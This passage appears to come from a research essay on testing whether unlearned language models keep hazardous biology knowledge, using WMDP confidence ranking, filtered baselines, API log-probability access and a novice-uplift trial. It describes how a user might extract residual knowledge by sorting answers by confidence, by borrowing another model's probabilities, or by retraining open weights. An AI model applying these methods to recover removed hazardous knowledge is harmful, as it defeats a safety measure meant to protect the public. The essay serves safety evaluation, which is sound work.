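- **Over-filtering.** The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The filtered models may lack some harmless biology, which would make their scores too low and exaggerate the residual knowledge in an unlearned model.
- **Missed documents.** A text can discuss a dangerous subject without using the listed terms. Knowledge from such texts would raise the baseline and hide residual knowledge.
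- **Model strength.** The researchers trained the original model only until it reached about 50% on WMDP biology, so it had less knowledge to lose than Zephyr-7B.

Comparing the unlearned model with both the strictly and the weakly filtered model would show how much the first two problems matter. If the unlearned model's confident answers are more accurate than both filtered models' confident answers, the choice of filter probably doesn't explain the difference. The comparison is only fair between versions of the same original model, because comparing an unlearned Zephyr-7B with one of these filtered models would mix the effect of unlearning with every other difference between them.

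### A test procedure

The following steps combine these controls into one test of whether confidence reveals residual knowledge:

1. **Fix the rules in advance.** Choose one confidence score, such as the gap between the top two options, and one coverage, such as the top 10%. Decide how to treat ties and refusals. Write all this down before calculating any accuracy.
2. **Rate the questions.** Ask at least two experts to mark each question as hazardous or harmless without seeing any model's answers. Mark separately whether the forget texts contain the answer. Make the hazardous questions the main test.
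3. **Rotate the options.** Show every question in four cyclic orders, and average each option's score over the four positions. Report how often the model picks each letter, so that readers can see any preference.
4. **Run the options-only control.** Repeat the test in the same four orders with the question hidden. Compare accuracy with and without the question for the answers that were most confident in the full test.
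5. **Score the answer texts too.** Repeat the ranking with the probability of each option's text, after subtracting its log-probability without the question. Report both formats even if they disagree.
6. **Test the original and a never-trained model.** Use the same questions, prompts and scoring for all three. Compare them at equal coverage and not at a fixed level of confidence.
7. **Report the whole curve.** Plot selective accuracy at every coverage, and give the AUROC and the rank of the correct option. To calculate intervals, resample the questions many times, keeping the four orders of each question together.
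8. **Correct for rules chosen afterwards.** If anyone tries other scores, cutoffs or ranks after seeing the results, pick an option at random to count as correct for each question, repeat the entire search and save the best result. Do this several thousand times. The share of random keys that do at least as well as the real one is the corrected p-value. It accounts for luck but not for clues in the wording, so the comparisons in steps 4 and 6 are still necessary.

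## Whether a small reliable subset is usable

Someone who acts only on a model's most confident answers faces the error rate of those answers, which can be far lower than the model's average. The difference grows when a task needs several right answers. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, all n are right with probability pⁿ:

| Accuracy of each answer | One answer | Three answers | Five answers | Ten answers |
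|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 55% | 55% | 17% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 25% | 1.6% | 0.1% | below 0.001% |

The middle row matches the most confident 10% of answers from the model that knows 4% of the biology questions. A user who sorts answers by confidence is about 50 times as likely to get five right as one who guesses, but would still fail 19 times out of 20.

A user who can check each answer before moving on will do better. If each answer is right 55% of the time, and the user can detect a wrong one and replace it once with an equally reliable answer, each step succeeds 80% of the time and all five succeed 32% of the time. Success is also more likely than the table shows if a model tends to get related answers all right or all wrong.

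The calculation assumes that the user can tell which answers are reliable, that the model can give those answers without being shown multiple-choice options, and that the model still knows the particular facts the user needs.

### Which confidence signals users can see

The adversary that Li and colleagues imagined could see a model's logits through a company's interface. Several current services give users less than that:

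- **Anthropic.** Developers can call Claude models through software written for OpenAI's interface. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this route ignores requests for token log-probabilities and always leaves the field for them empty.
- **Google.** Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced that one of Google's services would return log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. A year later, newer models had stopped returning them. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, asked why on Google's developer forum, and the reply was that this is intended for all Gemini 3 models.
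- **OpenAI.** The company's reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. A user in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. Another, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, obtained them from GPT-5.1 by switching reasoning off.

The forum posts are weaker evidence than the companies' own documentation, and any of these policies could change.

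Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it directly can read every score it produces. Common server software can return the log-probability of each output token and of the leading alternatives, as a user explains in *Add scores output from TGI*. But anyone who has the weights can also train the model further, which is how Li and colleagues recovered an unlearned model's cybersecurity performance. Confidence ranking would therefore add most for people who can only send questions to a company's service, but they are the least likely to see probabilities.

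These users can still ask the model how confident it is, or repeat a question and measure how often the answers agree. Researchers had the same problem in 2023, when neither GPT-4 nor Claude returned probabilities. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) took the answer from one model and the confidence from another, Llama 2, which had answered the same question. The table gives the average AUROC over 12 multiple-choice datasets.

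| Model that answered | Its own stated confidence | Llama 2's probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Claude v1.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The method works because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. GPT-4's correct answers had a correlation of 0.39 with those of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only 0.19 with those of a smaller version, whose confidence scores were also less useful.

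An ordinary model's confidence may not predict which questions an unlearned model answers correctly. It shows which questions ordinary models tend to get right, and unlearning may have removed those same answers. An ordinary model that knows the subject well could also answer the questions itself, so the user would have little reason to consult the unlearned one.

Users also have to choose a confidence cutoff, usually without an answer key. Sorting puts some answers at the top whether they are 90% or 25% accurate. A tester can find a good cutoff on WMDP, but it may not work for questions on other topics or in another format.

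### Questions without answer options

Each WMDP question includes the right answer among its four options, whereas someone with an open question usually has no list to choose from. A model that remembers the fact can answer in either format, but one with partial knowledge may only be able to rule out wrong options, which doesn't help when it has to produce its own answer. Users do sometimes bring their own options, as a cook does when deciding between two oven temperatures.

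Even a strong model that hasn't undergone unlearning can do badly on open-ended questions. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) presents a tool for searching the life-science literature and tests it on 91 questions, with the original answer options removed, whose answers appear only in the full text of research papers. Without any search, GPT-5.4 answered all 91 questions and got 17.6% right, so a user couldn't have used its willingness to answer as a sign of reliability. With ordinary web search, it answered 92.3% of the questions, and 76.2% of those answers were right.

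The questions are deliberately obscure, so the low score doesn't show how well the model recalls more widely published facts. The gain from web search suggests that a model's memory matters less when it can look things up. An unlearned model with search, or its user, might find a fact that the model no longer remembers.

Results from a revision of LAB-Bench, a 2024 test of practical biology research skills, also suggest that multiple-choice scores can overstate a model's ability. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes the original multiple-choice format as a concession that made grading easier, and introduces a new version with mostly open questions. Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new version, depending on the model and type of task. But removing the options can explain only part of the drop, because many of the new tasks also require the model to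 find the right paper or read a long file.

### Whether the needed facts survived

A model's answers may include a perfectly reliable subset that contains none of the facts a user needs. If the model can reliably supply 4% of the facts in a subject, and a task needs five facts chosen independently, there is an 82% chance that it can supply none of them and about a one in ten million chance (0.04⁵) that it can supply all five.

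But people don't have to get every fact from the same source. Someone who could find four of the five in textbooks would have a 4% chance of getting the fifth from the model. Someone missing two would have a 0.16% chance of getting both. A small reliable subset is therefore most useful to someone who already knows nearly everything the task requires.

The ten-million figure also depends on the surviving facts being spread evenly across topics. Suppose instead that they cluster by topic, and the five needed facts all come from one topic chosen at random. If the model retains a fraction q of the facts in a topic, where q varies by topic, the chance that it retains all five is the average of q⁵ over the topics. In every row of the next table, the model still retains 4% of the subject's facts overall.

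| Where the surviving facts are | Chance of knowing all five |
|---|---|
| 4% of the facts in every topic | 1 in 10 million |
| 20% of the facts in one-fifth of topics | 1 in 16,000 |
| 40% of the facts in one-tenth of topics | 1 in 1,000 |
| All the facts in one topic out of 25 | 1 in 25 |

Clustering doesn't help if the task draws on many topics. In the last row, a task that needed one fact from each of five topics would be impossible, because the model could supply at most one of the five facts.

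No published study appears to have measured whether the facts that survive unlearning cluster in this way, but there are reasons to expect it. Hu and colleagues found that the forget texts cover some cybersecurity questions much better than others, so nearly all of a model's knowledge of a topic that the texts barely mention could survive. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, unlearning removed the target fact but left two related facts.

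Ordinary models also have uneven knowledge. Shrivastava and colleagues reported that GPT-4 and the larger Llama 2 tended to make mistakes on related concepts, and Laurent and colleagues found that models' scores on DNA and protein tasks varied widely by task type. Unlearning might preserve this unevenness or remove it.

Testers could measure clustering with the existing questions. If experts sorted the 1,273 biology questions into 25 topics of about 51 each, a guesser would average 25% on each topic, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. A model that retained 40% of the facts in one topic and guessed at the rest would score about 55% on that topic, which would stand out even if its overall score were 28%. The testers would then need to check whether the topic was hazardous.

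The facts most useful to a malicious user may be less likely than others to survive unlearning, because developers choose the texts a model is trained to forget to cover dangerous material. WMDP can't show whether this is true because it excludes the questions that experts considered most sensitive.

### Reporting precision and coverage separately

LAB-Bench's original format separates the reliability of a model's answers from the number of questions it answers by including the option "Insufficient information" in each question. Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, a version of the test in a public collection from the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners, defines coverage as the share of questions on which the model chooses a different option. Precision, or selective accuracy, is the share of those questions that the model answers correctly, so overall accuracy equals precision × coverage.

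The model itself sets the coverage by answering some questions and not others. Recent results in *EMBL AI Librarian* show why this matters. The table gives averages over four types of task, without the search tool.

| Who answered | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.2% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.7% | 59.6% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.9% | 58.3% | 50.5% |
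| Human experts | 88.0% | 83.0% | 73.2% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have almost the same accuracy, but Claude's answers are more reliable because it declines more often. The contrast is sharper on questions about biological databases, where Claude correctly answered only 12.8% of all the questions but 50.6% of those it answered. Someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that it knew almost nothing about these databases.

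Adding an "I don't know" option to a test of an unlearned model would provide a confidence signal that any user can see, even when a service returns only text. But it would give just one point on the risk-coverage curve, and a cautious model might still be bad at ranking the answers it does give. Testers would also need to vary the option's position, because Gu and colleagues found that some unlearned models chose it mainly for where it appeared. A forced-choice run on the same questions would show what the model would have picked when it declined.

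Low coverage makes the estimate of precision less certain. If a model answered only 4% of the biology questions and was right on 80% of those, the estimate would be based on 51 answers and have a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

### From right answers to laboratory work

Short questions with one correct answer measure what a model knows effectively, but Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink argue in *Long-Form Tasks* that knowledge alone can't show how much a model would help a scientist. The best evidence on how much that knowledge helps in practice comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks without human guidance. Half could use the internet and the leading language models of the time, and the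 other half only the internet.

The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that researchers use to deliver genes. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval ran from about a quarter of the success rate without language models to 2.6 times that rate.

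Other results were more favourable to the models. In the group with language models, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, people with language models were also more likely to reach the step. After seeing the results, the researchers designed an analysis that combined all the tasks, and estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4 (plausible range 0.7 to 2.6).

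During the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants with language models requested materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct ones at a similar rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. A reliable confidence signal might help them recognise wrong answers. It would help less with practical skills, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

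The trial used models that had not been unlearned and had no safety classifiers, so it provides no evidence about residual knowledge. It suggests that a few surviving facts would not help a novice much, since even models with all their knowledge intact did not clearly increase how much work participants completed. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. It also excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so the inference can't be extended to trained biologists who lack only one or two facts.
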